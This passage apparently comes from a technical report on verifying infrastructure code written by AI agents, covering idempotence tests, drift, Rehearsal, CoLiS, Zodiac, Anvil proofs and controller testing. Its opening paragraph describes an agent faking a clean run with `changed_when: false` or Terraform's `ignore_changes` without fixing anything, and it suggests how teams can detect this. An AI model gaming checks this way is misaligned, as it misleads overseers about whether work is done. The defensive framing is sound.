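An agent under pressure to produce a clean result can get one without fixing anything. Ansible normally reports a shell task as a change every time it runs, but `changed_when: false` makes Ansible report the task as unchanged whatever it does. That is appropriate for a command that only reads information, but it would also let the `echo` line that appends to the nginx file pass. Terraform's `ignore_changes` can similarly hide a recurring difference. A team can search an agent's edits for both settings and ask for a reason.

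A clean second run is evidence only about the state the machine started in. A more thorough test of the nginx playbook would prepare nine disposable machines, one for each row of the table, and run the playbook twice on each. Stopping the first run after each of the three tasks would add 27 tests and could expose faults like those in the Tomcat cookbook. These tests would be tedious to do by hand but easy to automate, and an agent could write them itself. Larger configurations have too many starting states to test them all, so a tester has to select the likely ones, such as a fresh machine, the current production setup and a machine on which a run stopped halfway.

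Passing all these tests would not show that D is what the user wanted, since a playbook with the wrong port also passes them. The test also depends on the provider, because the code that makes a change usually also reads the result. If a cloud firewall provider ignores one of the rules, it will neither create that rule nor detect that it is missing, and the second run will report no changes.

Requesting a page on port 8080 from another machine would detect the wrong port, the server still using old settings and perhaps the missing firewall rule. A second run would detect none of these. But the request wouldn't show that the script had appended its block twice, so the two tests complement each other.

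### Looking for drift

Repeating the same comparison later can find drift. A team might run `terraform plan -detailed-exitcode` every night. If nobody has edited the configuration or updated the provider, exit code 2 usually means that something outside Terraform has changed a resource. The `-refresh-only` option shows such changes separately, in a plan that only updates Terraform's record to match the real system. HashiCorp recommends this kind of plan after deliberate changes, for example during an incident.

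Whether to undo the drift is a separate decision. If an administrator moved nginx to port 9090 during an outage, reapplying the declaration would move it back, possibly while the outage continued. An agent that detects drift should therefore report it and try to find out who made the change, unless the team has already decided that the declaration always takes precedence.

Agents can also look for drift in places that no provider reads, such as logs and performance measurements. But their tools may return wrong information without any error. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that checks whether a machine is reachable by looking up its address in a list and contacting that address. If the network has since given the address to another device, that device replies and the tool reports that the machine is fine.

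RIVA uses two language-model agents. The verifying agent goes through the specification and chooses properties to check. The other agent finds a way to check each property, runs the check and records the result in a shared history. The verifying agent may draw a conclusion only after K checks of the same property, each with a different tool. With K = 2, for instance, the checks might be pinging a machine and sending it a message. The checks should not depend on the same components. For example, a program can request logs through Kubernetes or read the log files directly on the machine, and a fault that affects one method probably won't affect the other.

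The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark that introduces faults into cloud applications and asks agents to detect, locate or explain them. To simulate unreliable tools, they made either the log tool or the metrics tool return nothing. They compared RIVA with a single agent that used the same open language model, released in 2025.

| System | All tools correct | Log tool faulty | Measurement tool faulty |
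|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a faulty tool, the average success rate rose from 27.3% for the single agent to 50.0% for RIVA with two checks. It also rose when all the tools worked. Requiring a second check seems to have helped even then, perhaps because it kept the verifying agent from settling on its first explanation. Abuzakuk and colleagues instead attribute most of that improvement to dividing the work between two agents, but RIVA with one check also has two agents and did no better than the single agent. When the tools worked, RIVA with two checks also needed at most 17 steps per task, while a third of the single agent's attempts reached the limit of 45.

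The faulty tools barely affected the single agent's average, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether RIVA can cope with bad information. An empty response is also easier to distrust than a plausible wrong answer, such as the reply from the wrong device. The zeros in the last row come from an overly rigid rule that required three different ways to check a property. AIOpsLab didn't offer that many, so the agents kept looking until they ran out of steps. The researchers suggest letting RIVA continue with less confidence when it can't find enough independent checks.

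## Proving properties of a declaration before it runs

A test of a declaration covers only the starting states someone thought to prepare. A proof can cover every starting state without running the declaration, but it needs a mathematical model of everything the declaration can do. Shambaugh and colleagues built such a model for Puppet in a tool called Rehearsal, which checks whether a manifest, Puppet's name for a declaration, is deterministic, meaning that every order in which Puppet may process the resources gives the same result. It also checks whether the manifest is idempotent.

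### A manifest with a missing dependency

This manifest installs the Apache web server and replaces the default site configuration that comes with it:

```
file {'/etc/apache2/sites-available/000-default.conf':
  content => 'our site' }
package {'apache2': ensure => present }
```

The author hasn't declared a dependency, so Puppet may process the two resources in either order. On a fresh machine, starting with the file fails because the package hasn't created the directory yet. On a machine that already has Apache, both orders work, so a test there would pass.

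Rehearsal first compiles the manifest to a graph, with a node for each resource and an arrow for each dependency. It has to read the whole manifest to do this, because some Puppet features can change resources defined elsewhere in the manifest. For example, one line can make all of the user carol's files unreadable to others. A reviewer who reads only an agent's edit could miss such an effect. The Apache manifest produces two nodes and no arrows, so the two resources can be applied in either order.

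Rehearsal then translates each resource into a small program in a language called FS. An FS program can create directories, create, copy and remove files, remove empty directories, and check what exists at a path. FS has no loops, so every program finishes, and each program names a fixed set of paths. Simplified, the two programs are:

```
package apache2:
  if nothing exists at /etc/apache2/apache2.conf:
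    create /etc/apache2 and /etc/apache2/sites-available if missing
    create /etc/apache2/apache2.conf with content "A"
    create /etc/apache2/sites-available/000-default.conf with content "B"

site file:
  if 000-default.conf is a file, remove it
  create 000-default.conf with content "our site"
```

Rehearsal gets a package's file list from a tool such as Debian's `apt-file`. The list doesn't include the files' contents, so Rehearsal gives each file unique placeholder contents, such as "A" or "B". In FS, creating a file causes an error if its directory is missing.

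A manifest is deterministic if each starting state leads to exactly one result, where an error also counts as a result:

```
For every starting state s:
    the permitted orders, run from s, all give the same result.
```

A machine without the directory `/etc/apache2` is a counterexample, because installing the package first produces the custom site, while writing the file first produces an error. The author can fix the manifest by declaring that the file depends on the package, which leaves only one order.

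### Making the check fast enough

The number of possible orders grows as quickly here as it did in the Puppet tests. Three resources without dependencies already allow six orders. A single package can also contain hundreds of files. The package for the version control program git, which the manifest might also install, has more than 500.

Rehearsal first looks for resources that commute, meaning that swapping their order never changes the result. Two resources pass the usual quick test if neither writes to anything the other reads or writes. Most packages fail it because they create shared directories such as `/usr/bin` if these are missing. Rehearsal therefore treats "make sure this directory exists" as a separate kind of operation, which two packages can perform in either order. It can then establish that git commutes with both Apache and the site file.

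If a resource commutes with everything that could run after it, Rehearsal can move it to the end of every order. All the orders then finish with the same step, so that step can't make their results differ, and Rehearsal eliminates it. Removing git leaves the original two orders. Eliminating one resource often lets Rehearsal eliminate others that conflicted only with it.

Rehearsal also ignores files that only one resource uses. Apache's package has more than 200 files, but the site resource changes only one of them. The others can't make the two orders produce different results, so Rehearsal leaves out the steps that write them.

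It turns whatever remains into a logical formula and passes it to Z3, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The values describe what exists at each path before the run. A solution is a starting state from which two orders give different results. If Z3 proves that there is no solution, the manifest is deterministic.

The formula can cover every possible file system because an FS program is almost never affected by paths it doesn't name. The exception is a program that removes a directory or checks whether it is empty, because the result depends on files the program may not name. Rehearsal therefore adds an invented file to the formula for each such directory. Shambaugh and colleagues prove that the check then finds every difference and reports no false ones, provided the FS programs describe the resources correctly.

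### Idempotence and other properties

Once Rehearsal has established that all the orders are equivalent, it can pick one and treat the manifest as a single program, e. Testing for idempotence then means comparing e with two runs of e:

```
e  ≡  e; e
```

The symbol ≡ means that both sides give the same result, or both give an error, from every starting state. If the manifest is deterministic, checking this takes one comparison, however many orders the manifest permits. Relying on one comparison would be unsafe for a nondeterministic manifest, because the second run might use a different order from the first.

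The corrected Apache manifest passes because, on the second run, Apache is already installed and the manifest writes the same text to the site file. The manifest from the previous section that copies a file and then deletes the original does not pass, because e can succeed but e followed by e always ends in an error.

A manifest that fails on every machine passes both checks, since it always gives the same result and a second run doesn't change that. Rehearsal has another check, closer to the predicate D, that tests whether every successful run leaves a chosen file with its declared content. This would reveal if another resource overwrites that content.

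The translation could also supply a frame condition, although Shambaugh and colleagues use the translation for other purposes. An FS program can change only the paths it names, so translating an agent's manifest gives a complete list of the files the manifest could change, as far as the model is accurate. A separate program could compare that list with the files the agent had permission to change.

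### Results on real manifests

Shambaugh and colleagues tried Rehearsal on 13 manifests from GitHub and Puppet's public module collection. Six had ordering bugs, including one that was previously unknown. Several lacked a dependency between a package and its configuration file, as in the Apache example. Another lacked a dependency between a user account and the user's SSH keys.

With all the reductions turned on, Rehearsal checked each manifest for determinism in under two seconds and for idempotence in under one. These times exclude fetching package file lists, which can take several seconds. Four manifests were unfinished after ten minutes without the commutativity check, and two were still unfinished with that check on but without ignoring unshared files. The researchers had also tried running the different orders in containers, which took several hours for manifests with fewer than ten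 resources.

The reductions don't help when many resources conflict. In an artificial test, several resources wrote to the same file, so Rehearsal had to consider every order. With six resources, there were 720 possible orders and the check took more than two minutes. The researchers consider this situation very unlikely in practice. Ordinary manifests may well be fast to check, but the sample of 13 is small.

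A proof about the graph is useful only if Puppet would build the same graph from the text. Fu and colleagues studied this earlier step, in which Puppet compiles a manifest to a catalog for one machine. They wrote exact rules for µPuppet, a subset of Puppet 4.8, and an implementation, which they tested against Puppet. The rules cover classes, which are named groups of resources that a manifest can include in several places. Puppet looks up the variables in a class when the manifest first includes it, so moving that first inclusion can change the resources even if the text of the class stays the same. An agent that reorganizes a manifest could cause this by accident, but one can predict the result from µPuppet's rules.

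### Why one shell command removes the guarantee

None of the 13 manifests contained an embedded command, because Shambaugh and colleagues deliberately left such manifests out. Suppose an agent adds one line to the corrected Apache manifest:

```
exec {'/usr/local/bin/tune-apache': }
```

Rehearsal can't translate this into FS because the manifest doesn't show what `tune-apache` does. The program might adjust one setting, overwrite the site file or delete the Apache directory. Someone could also edit the program and change what it does.

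This uncertainty affects the other resources too, because Rehearsal can't establish that any of them commutes with a command that might write anywhere. It also can't ignore Apache's other files, since the command might read them. Declaring exactly when the command runs would settle the order, but Z3 would still have no formula for the command's effect, so it couldn't compare e with e followed by e. Any proof about the remaining resources would have to assume that the command leaves their files alone.

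Embedded commands are common, as the Chef cookbooks showed. A team that wants such proofs for an agent's work could therefore have a program reject every manifest that contains an `exec`, or send those manifests to a person for review.

Many ordinary packages also run a shell script after installation to create more files, but Rehearsal models only the files in each package's list. Its proofs about the Apache manifest therefore assume that Apache's installation script doesn't interfere.

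### Analyzing the shell scripts themselves

In *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* (2020), Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues in the French research project CoLiS examined all 28,814 of these installation scripts in a 2019 version of Debian. The scripts run with full administrator rights when someone installs, upgrades or removes a package, so a mistake can delete files that belong to other packages.

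CoLiS first translates a script into a simpler language with precisely defined behavior. It then executes the script symbolically, starting from a description of many possible file systems and following each way the script could continue. This requires a specification of every Unix command in the script. The specification of `rm`, for example, has a success case, where the file exists and is deleted and everything else stays the same. It also has error cases, where the path is missing or leads to a directory and nothing changes.

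A script in the `rancid-cgi` package runs `rm` on `/etc/rancid/apache.conf`. CoLiS followed the error cases and found that the script fails if that path is a directory. A test on an ordinary machine would probably never have covered this case.

Real scripts were much less complex than the shell language allows. Only 3,008 of them had a variable whose value changed, and none had a function that called itself. Nearly all the `while` loops followed one pattern, which CoLiS could turn into a simple loop over a list. An agent's short installation script may be similarly easy to analyze.

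CoLiS could translate only 77% of the scripts. The researchers defined nine scenarios for each package, such as installing it or running one of its scripts twice, and CoLiS completed 40% of them. Most failures came from commands or options that nobody had specified. The researchers reported 152 bugs over several years, and Debian's developers had fixed 96 by publication. Simple text checks found 95 of the 152, and symbolic execution found only five.

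| | Rehearsal | CoLiS |
|---|---|---|
| What people must model | Each kind of Puppet resource | The shell language, and each command with its options |
| Orders of execution | All permitted orders | The order in the script |
| Loops | None to analyze | Up to a fixed number of repetitions |
| Sample | 13 manifests without embedded commands | All 28,814 Debian installation scripts |
| Coverage | All 13 | 40% of scenarios completely, 12% partly |
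| Test for idempotence | Same final file system | Same exit code |
| Bugs found | Ordering bugs in 6 manifests | 152, including 5 from symbolic execution |

The samples are too different for a fair comparison of the bug counts. Rehearsal's complete coverage was largely due to the choice of manifests, while CoLiS analyzed an entire operating system's scripts in about half an hour.

Debian requires its scripts to be idempotent, and says that a second call after an interruption should finish whatever the first left undone. Becker and colleagues couldn't turn this into a precise condition, so they only compared the exit codes of two runs, which revealed one bug. A script that appends the same line to a file on every run isn't idempotent, but it would pass this test because it returns the same code each time.

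The models are also incomplete. CoLiS ignores file permissions and timestamps, and it can't follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other paths. The researchers tested the translation from shell but didn't prove it correct. Greenberg and Blatt (2019) wrote a precise definition of the shell in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* and ran the CoLiS interpreter on their 161 tests. It passed eight, mostly because it lacked many shell features.

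Shseer, a tool that finds bugs in shell scripts by analyzing their effects on files, needs an exact specification of what each command requires and changes. To reduce the effort of writing these specifications, *Caruca* (2025) presents a system that generates them by running commands, recording their requests to the operating system and comparing the files before and after. This could extend the analysis to many more commands, but a specification based on observed runs may miss behavior that those runs did not trigger.

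Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* that shell users should have the kind of analysis before execution that most other languages offer. In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues (2026) address effects of shell programs that are severe and often irreversible. They attribute the difficulty of analyzing these programs partly to the shell's reliance on outside programs and on the state of the machine, which is also why Rehearsal can't handle an `exec`.

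An agent could also use shell commands to produce a declaration instead of embedding them in it. *INFRAFIX* (Saavedra, Ferreira and Mendes, 2025) describes a tool that can observe which files an administrator's shell commands affect and read those files' new properties. A solver then looks for edits to Ansible, Puppet, Chef or Terraform code that would produce the same properties. The agent could experiment in the shell on a test machine and submit only the resulting declaration.

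InfraFix found a suitable edit in 95.7% of 254,288 artificial repair tasks. These tasks supplied the desired properties directly, so they tested the editing but not the translation of shell commands into properties. The researchers also didn't deploy the repaired texts, so success means only that the edited text describes the desired state.

### Rules mined from cloud configurations

Rehearsal's method would be hard to apply to a cloud, because outsiders can't read the code that decides whether a request succeeds. Microsoft's Azure, for instance, requires a virtual machine and its network card to be in the same region. Terraform accepts a configuration that breaks this rule, and Azure then rejects it during deployment.

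In *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, Qiu, Kon and colleagues (2024) built Zodiac to discover such rules automatically. Zodiac writes its rules as if-then statements about connected resources. This one amounts to:

```
For every virtual machine v and network card n:
    if v uses n, then region(v) = region(n)
```

Zodiac found its rules by searching about 6,000 public Terraform projects for patterns that fit 84 templates. This produced about 9,800 candidates.

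Filtering by two statistics, confidence and lift, then removed more than half of the rules. Confidence is the share of cases meeting a rule's "if" part that also meet its "then" part. Lift is confidence divided by the share of all cases that meet the "then" part. A rule whose "then" part is true almost everywhere has a lift close to 1, which suggests that its two parts are unrelated. OpenAI's GPT-4 filled in details missing from the projects, such as how many network cards each type of virtual machine can have.

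Zodiac tested the surviving rules on Azure itself. For each rule, it deployed a small configuration that followed the rule and a slightly changed version that broke it. It accepted the rule if the first deployment succeeded and the second failed.

Zodiac used Z3 to look for changes that would break only the rule under test. Moving a network card to another region, for example, could also break the rule that the card and its network must be in the same region. Zodiac therefore tested that rule first, in a configuration without a virtual machine. When rules could not be separated, Zodiac accepted or rejected them as a group.

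After three days of tests, Zodiac had accepted 539 rules. The researchers searched for working configurations that broke them, which exposed 17 rules as false, and found another 12 false rules by hand, leaving 510. Terraform's validation correctly identified the problem in only about 4% of a sample of configurations that broke these rules. The rules revealed errors in 85 of the projects and in four examples from the official documentation for Terraform's Azure provider.

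One of those examples gave an application gateway a "Basic" internet address, but the gateway needs a "Standard" one. Changing only that word would break another rule, because the example also set the address's allocation to "Dynamic", which a Standard address can't use. An agent that relied on Azure's error messages might need several failed deployments to fix everything, while a check against the rules could report each problem before the first deployment.

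One false rule shows how mining differs from proof. Zodiac had inferred that a virtual machine on a network must specify a source image. The configuration without an image failed to deploy, as expected, but only because it also lacked a setting that lets the machine use an existing disk. So few public projects used this setting that Zodiac left it out of its analysis.

A proof in Rehearsal covers every starting state in its model, whereas a rule mined by Zodiac generalizes from a pattern in public projects and two test deployments, one that worked and one that failed. The failure may have had another cause, so Qiu and colleagues say their tests can't guarantee that a rule is correct. A configuration that follows all 510 rules may still fail because of a requirement that Zodiac didn't find. The rules also don't cover services that are missing from a particular region or limits on a particular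 account, and Azure can change its requirements at any time.

A team could run the mined rules on Terraform plans, like the policy rules described earlier. If an agent's configuration breaks a mined rule, the agent should check Azure's documentation before changing anything, because the rule itself may be wrong. An agent that trusted the false rule about source images would replace a virtual machine's existing disk with a fresh image, and the new configuration would deploy without an error.

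## Verifying the engine once instead of every script

Proofs about a declaration assume that the engine carries it out correctly. Rehearsal, for example, assumes that Puppet installs packages and writes files as the model describes. But an engine is also a program, so its developers can try to prove its code correct.

Being able to verify the engine once, instead of every script, is one of the main arguments for having agents write declarations. An agent that writes shell scripts produces new, untested code with each request. If agents write only declarations, the code that acts on the system is the engine, which all its users share and which changes slowly. One proof about the engine can cover every declaration, including those not yet written.

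*Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presented the first such proofs for Kubernetes controllers. Anvil is a framework for writing controllers in Rust and proving that they work. Verus checks the proofs using Z3, the solver that Rehearsal also uses.

### Eventually stable reconciliation

A proof needs an exact statement of what a correct controller does. Sun and colleagues call theirs eventually stable reconciliation, or ESR:

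```
for every description d:
    □( □desire(d)  ⇒  ◇□match(d) )
```

At any moment, `desire(d)` is true if d is the current description of the desired state, and `match(d)` is true if the cluster matches d. The symbols □ ("from now on, always") and ◇ ("now or at some later moment") come from temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic.

`◇□match(d)` means that the cluster eventually matches d and keeps matching it. Reaching the match is called progress, and keeping it is called stability. The condition `□desire(d)` limits this requirement to descriptions that stay in force, since no controller could keep up with a user who changes the description every second. The outer □ applies the rule from every moment onward. If a user changes the number of copies from three to five on Tuesday and leaves it there, the controller must reach five, regardless of what happened earlier.

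Suppose a user asks for three copies of a server and never changes the request. These are the numbers of running copies over time in three possible executions:

```
breaks progress     0  1  2  2  2  2  2  2 ...   (stays at 2)
breaks stability    0  1  2  3  2  3  2  3 ...   (alternates forever)
satisfies ESR       0  1  3  2  3  3  3  3 ...   (stays at 3)
```

The third execution loses a copy along the way, which ESR allows because the number eventually settles at three.

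ESR guarantees a result only if the description stops changing. But a controller has no information about future changes, so it has to work toward each description as if it were the last. ESR also sets no deadline, so a controller that took a year would satisfy it.

Testing can't settle whether a controller has this property. In a shorter article, also titled *Anvil*, Sun, Gu and colleagues (2024) point out that a tester watching from outside can't distinguish a controller that will never finish from one that is slow. Logicians call a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a test can catch a violation when it occurs.

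### A crash between two steps

ZooKeeper is a program that other distributed programs use to coordinate their work. To set up a ZooKeeper cluster, a controller creates three Kubernetes objects: a network service, a configuration object, and a stateful set, which keeps a number of containers running with their own storage. Sun and colleagues illustrate a common bug with this code, slightly simplified:

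```
if the network service does not exist:
    create the network service
    create the configuration object
create the stateful set
```

If the controller crashes just after creating the network service, Kubernetes restarts it and the code runs again from the top. The service now exists, so the controller skips both indented lines and creates the stateful set. It will never create the configuration object, however often it runs. The controller does check the cluster again after restarting, which Google's engineers argued is how controllers survive crashes, but it checks only for the service.

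The version written with Anvil checks each object separately and sends at most one request per step. The proof that it satisfies ESR has two parts. The first shows that eventually faults stop, other controllers stop interfering, and the description stays the same. The second shows that under those conditions the controller reaches the desired state from any state, including one with a service but no configuration object.

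For the second part, the developer proves that the controller's current round of work ends, that a new round begins, and that the new round creates or updates every object. This last stage is a chain of statements of the form "P leads to Q". To prove one link, the developer chooses an action A and shows three things:

1. While P is true, every possible action either keeps P true or makes Q true.
2. If A happens while P is true, Q becomes true.
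3. A is possible whenever P is true.

Anvil also assumes that an action that stays possible will eventually happen. For example, P could be "a request to create the configuration object is on its way", A "the cluster handles the request", and Q "the configuration object exists". With the buggy code, the proof fails one step earlier, because no action ever sends that request when the service exists and the configuration object doesn't. The developer can't prove that step, so Verus won't accept the proof.

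To prove stability, the developer shows that once the cluster matches the description, no possible action can make it stop matching. Old requests complicate this because a controller may crash after sending a request, and the request may arrive after the user has changed the description it was based on. The proof has to show that all such requests eventually leave the network. A delayed write of this kind helped cause the AWS outage of October 2025.

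### Three verified controllers

Sun and colleagues verified controllers for ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ (which passes messages between programs), and FluentBit (which collects logs). The trusted lines in this table include the statements to be proved and code that the proofs assume is correct.

| Controller | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Trusted lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZooKeeper | 1,134 | 8,352 | 7.4 | 950 |
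| RabbitMQ | 1,598 | 7,228 | 4.5 | 548 |
| FluentBit | 1,208 | 8,395 | 6.9 | 828 |

Writing and verifying each controller took about two and a half months of one person's work. The first ESR proof took about two person-months, but the other two took about two weeks each because the researchers could reuse its strategy. They then added 28 features to a basic FluentBit controller. On average, a feature took less than a day and changed 47 lines, 19 of them in the proof. That much work is reasonable for a program that many people use for years, but would be hard to justify for a script that runs once.

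The proofs also exposed bugs. The RabbitMQ controller had inherited a naming rule from the official controller that could give the network services of two RabbitMQ clusters the same name. The controller would then keep changing the shared service to suit one cluster and then the other. The researchers found the bug because they couldn't prove stability. Earlier automated testing had missed the same bug in the official controller.

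Progress since then seems slow. In June 2024, Sun, Gu and colleagues were working on verified versions of three controllers that come with Kubernetes, including the one for Deployments. A May 2025 copy of Anvil's documentation on ecosyste.ms still lists only the original three as finished. Kubernetes has thousands of controllers, and Sun (2025), in *Verification and Testing of Cloud Infrastructure Systems*, proposes replacing existing ones with verified ones one at a time and testing the rest in the meantime.

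### What the proofs assume

The proofs allow the controller to crash, and its requests to fail, any number of times, but they assume that these faults eventually stop. They need some such assumption because a controller that crashed at every step could never finish. Faults never stop permanently in a real cluster, but a long enough quiet period should have the same effect, since the controller behaves the same whether or not another fault is coming. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026), which presents a faster way for Kubernetes controllers to exchange messages, makes a weaker assumption. It allows connections to keep failing forever, as long as they keep returning for long enough to pass messages through the whole chain of controllers. Its convergence check used TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave, whereas Anvil's proofs extend to the controller's actual code.

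Anvil's framework adds 7,817 lines of trusted code to those in the table, for a total of more than 10,000, compared with 3,940 lines of verified controller code. Most of the trusted code is simple and translates Kubernetes objects into a form that Verus can handle. But it also includes a model of how Kubernetes behaves, and the proofs depend on that model being right.

After finishing the proofs, Sun and colleagues also tested the controllers. None of the 854 tests with deliberate crashes found a bug, but one of 993 other tests did. To change the number of ZooKeeper servers, the controller has to send requests to ZooKeeper itself, and the researchers had written a model of how ZooKeeper responds. The model left out the case in which a bad setting leaves ZooKeeper running but unable to accept changes. The controller got stuck in that case, although the proof was valid for the model.

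For ZooKeeper, `match` checks that the three objects exist in Kubernetes' database and have the right properties, such as the number of copies. Other controllers then have to start the containers. If they can't, the objects still match the description even though no ZooKeeper server is running.

### Proofs written by language models

Language models might take over the work of writing 8,000 lines of proof. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks from eight systems verified with Verus, including 63 from an Anvil controller. Each task supplies the code, its specification and the statements of any lemmas (intermediate results) that the human experts used. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the models tested, completed 94% of the tasks overall and 83% of those from the Anvil controller, its lowest rate on any system.

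Without the experts' lemmas, Opus 4.5 proved only 41% of the controller tasks that had used them, at an average cost of $96 per task. One failed task cost more than $500. These proofs often require a stronger claim than the one the developer wants. For example, to prove that the number of RabbitMQ copies never falls, you first have to prove that no request in the network would reduce it. The models had trouble finding such claims. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025 and newer models are much stronger, so these figures probably understate what models can do now.

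Models have also contributed proofs to software under development. *KVerus* (2026) describes a system that wrote 1,387 lines of proof for part of the operating system Asterinas and verified 23 functions that had no proof before. People still review the results, but a wrong proof does little harm because Verus rejects it.

If proofs took little effort to write, an agent could prove each script correct, which would weaken the argument for verifying only the engine. But each script would still need its own specification of the state the machine should end up in, which is much the same as a declaration. Someone would also have to model every command in the script, as the CoLiS researchers did for Debian. With a verified engine, the general statement of correctness stays the same and only the description d changes.

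### Bugs in unverified controllers

Most controllers have no proof of correctness, and testing shows that they need more scrutiny. In *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2022) built a tool called Sieve and ran it on ten popular Kubernetes controllers. Sieve records how a controller changes the cluster in a normal run, then repeats the run many times, each time with a fault at a chosen moment, and compares the results. The faults make the controller restart from a half-finished state, act on outdated information, or miss a change, all of which a reliable controller should handle.

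Sieve found 46 serious bugs, whose consequences included outages, data loss and security holes. Developers had confirmed 35 and fixed 22 by publication. Only 3.5% of Sieve's reports were false alarms, and testing each controller took less than seven hours on 11 machines.

One bug was in a controller for the distributed database Cassandra. To shrink the database, the controller deletes a container, records that the removal has entered its final phase, and then deletes the container's storage. Sieve crashed the controller after the first step. After restarting, the controller still had the removal recorded as at the beginning, so it looked for the container, didn't find it, and reported an error. Every later attempt failed the same way, so the controller could no longer resize the database or delete the leftover storage.

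An ESR proof would have ruled out this bug. Sun, Ma and colleagues report that Sieve and a later testing tool, Acto, tested 16 controllers and found 70 bugs that kept a controller from ever reaching the desired state. These were 69% of all the bugs the two tools found, so even a complete set of ESR proofs might leave many of the others.

Outdated information still causes bugs in controllers in 2026. Kubernetes (2026) introduced features in version 1.36 to reduce the problem, and explained that developers usually discover these bugs only after a controller has done something wrong in production.

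People who share an engine also share its bugs. In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 412 real failures of operators, programs that manage applications on platforms such as Kubernetes. They accept that operators largely prevent human mistakes, but warn that an operator's own reliability now affects every application it manages. Unlike a faulty script, which usually does its damage when someone runs it, a faulty controller can repeat the damage for as long as it runs. But one correction to a shared controller helps everyone who installs it.

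### Controllers that undo each other's work

Even controllers that each work as intended can together keep a cluster from settling. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster in which the scheduler, which assigns containers to machines, was configured to spread them evenly if possible but also to prefer certain machines. These preferences conflicted, so it placed the containers unevenly. Another controller, the descheduler, removes badly placed containers and was configured to treat even spreading as a strict rule. It removed some containers, the Deployment controller replaced them, the scheduler placed the replacements unevenly again, and the cycle repeated endlessly.

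Kivi looks for such problems by model checking, which means exploring every order in which the programs in a model could act. Liu and colleagues modeled six common controllers from their source code. A user supplies the cluster's configuration, the events to consider, such as machine failures, and the properties that should hold. If some order of actions violates a property, Kivi reports that order as an example.

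A large cluster has far too many states to explore, so Kivi starts with the smallest useful one and adds machines and containers step by step. Liu and colleagues expected that if a configuration can go wrong, it can usually do so in a small cluster. Their test cases fit this expectation, since none of the failures needed more than three machines and six containers. One of the failures shows why so few can be enough:

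```
two rules:   container counts on any two machines differ by at most 1
             container counts in the two zones differ by at most 1

                 zone 1                   zone 2
             machine A  machine B        machine C
5 copies         2          1                2         both rules hold
6 copies         2          2                2         zones: 4 and 2
```

Six copies satisfy the first rule only if each machine has two, but then the zones differ by two copies. The sixth copy therefore never starts, even though each rule looks reasonable and five copies work.

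Kivi checked most of its test cases within 100 seconds and all of them within 25 minutes. It also found two new issues in a controller's code. But a clean result isn't a proof, because a problem might appear only in a larger cluster or involve a controller that Kivi doesn't model. The result also depends on the configuration, so even after verifying each controller once, a team would have to run Kivi again whenever an agent changed the relevant settings.

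### What a correct engine can still do

Like the predicate D, ESR doesn't constrain the path to the desired state. A controller could delete a database's storage, create new storage and still satisfy ESR, unless `match` covered the data. Developers have to state and prove protections against such behavior separately for each application.

Sun, Ma and colleagues set out to prove that a Kubernetes controller for RabbitMQ never reduces the number of copies in a cluster, because RabbitMQ can lose data when its cluster shrinks. At first they had Kubernetes reject any edit that lowered the number of copies in a description. While attempting the proof, they found that this check wasn't enough. If a user deleted a description that asked for five copies and created a new one that asked for three, the controller could find the old stateful set before it was removed and reduce it to three copies. They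 fixed this by making the controller wait until Kubernetes had removed the old stateful set.

Nearly all providers are unverified as well, and they may be harder to verify than controllers. A proof about a Terraform provider would need a model of the cloud service it calls, and the service's owner can change how it behaves at any time. The ZooKeeper bug that survived Anvil's proofs came from this kind of model, even though ZooKeeper's code is public. Providers also have simpler bugs, such as the one in Chef that created a directory for a user who didn't exist.

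A verified engine will still carry out an agent's mistaken declaration. ESR covers every description d, including one that specifies one ZooKeeper server when the user wanted three. The controller will then work toward one server, and if an engineer raises the number directly in the stateful set, the controller will lower it again. The engineer has to correct the declaration for the fix to last.

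## How well agents write declarations

Whether agents should write declarations depends partly on how often they get them wrong, and on whether they would make fewer mistakes with commands.

### Terraform against the command line

Yang and colleagues ran what seems to be the only direct comparison. Their four prototype agents had to create, update and monitor virtual machines on Azure. The three creation tasks were to create a single machine, three machines on one network, and three machines behind a load balancer. Each agent tried each creation task eight times, with the request worded differently each time. The three update tasks were to attach a disk, turn on startup logging, and convert a machine from "standard" to "spot". The five monitoring tasks included finding a machine's public address and listing its disks.

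The table gives each agent's success rate and average number of steps. A step is one action, such as running a script or clicking a button.

| Interface | Creation | Updates | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | 67%, 4.5 steps | 67%, 2 steps | 80%, 1.25 steps |
| Command line | 100%, 1.6 steps | 67%, 3 steps | 80%, 1 step |
| Terraform | 100%, 2 steps | 33%, 5 steps | 40%, 2.5 steps |
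| Web portal | 33%, 46 steps | 67%, 20 steps | 100%, 2.75 steps |

The agent created machines as reliably with Terraform as with the command line. Terraform took slightly more steps because the agent wrote the configuration in one step and deployed it in another.

The Terraform agent did worst at updates. Yang and colleagues explain that its state record didn't fit into the model's context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, so the agent had to edit the configuration without seeing everything that existed. They expect longer context windows to help. However, it did best at the conversion to "spot", where the others failed to save an image of the machine. The published results don't give scores for individual updates, but 33% would fit an agent that completed only the conversion, and 67% would fit agents that completed only the other two updates. If so, an agent with both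 interfaces might have completed all three.

The test is too small to show which interface is better. With three update tasks, a single task could account for the difference between 33% and 67%. All the tasks involved one kind of resource in one cloud. The three agents that wrote code used Azure Copilot, a version of GPT-4 adapted to Azure, and the web agent used GPT-4o, so the newest model tested dates from 2024. Two of the main reasons for using declarations are to avoid unwanted side effects and to make the work easier for a person to check, and the success rates measure neither.

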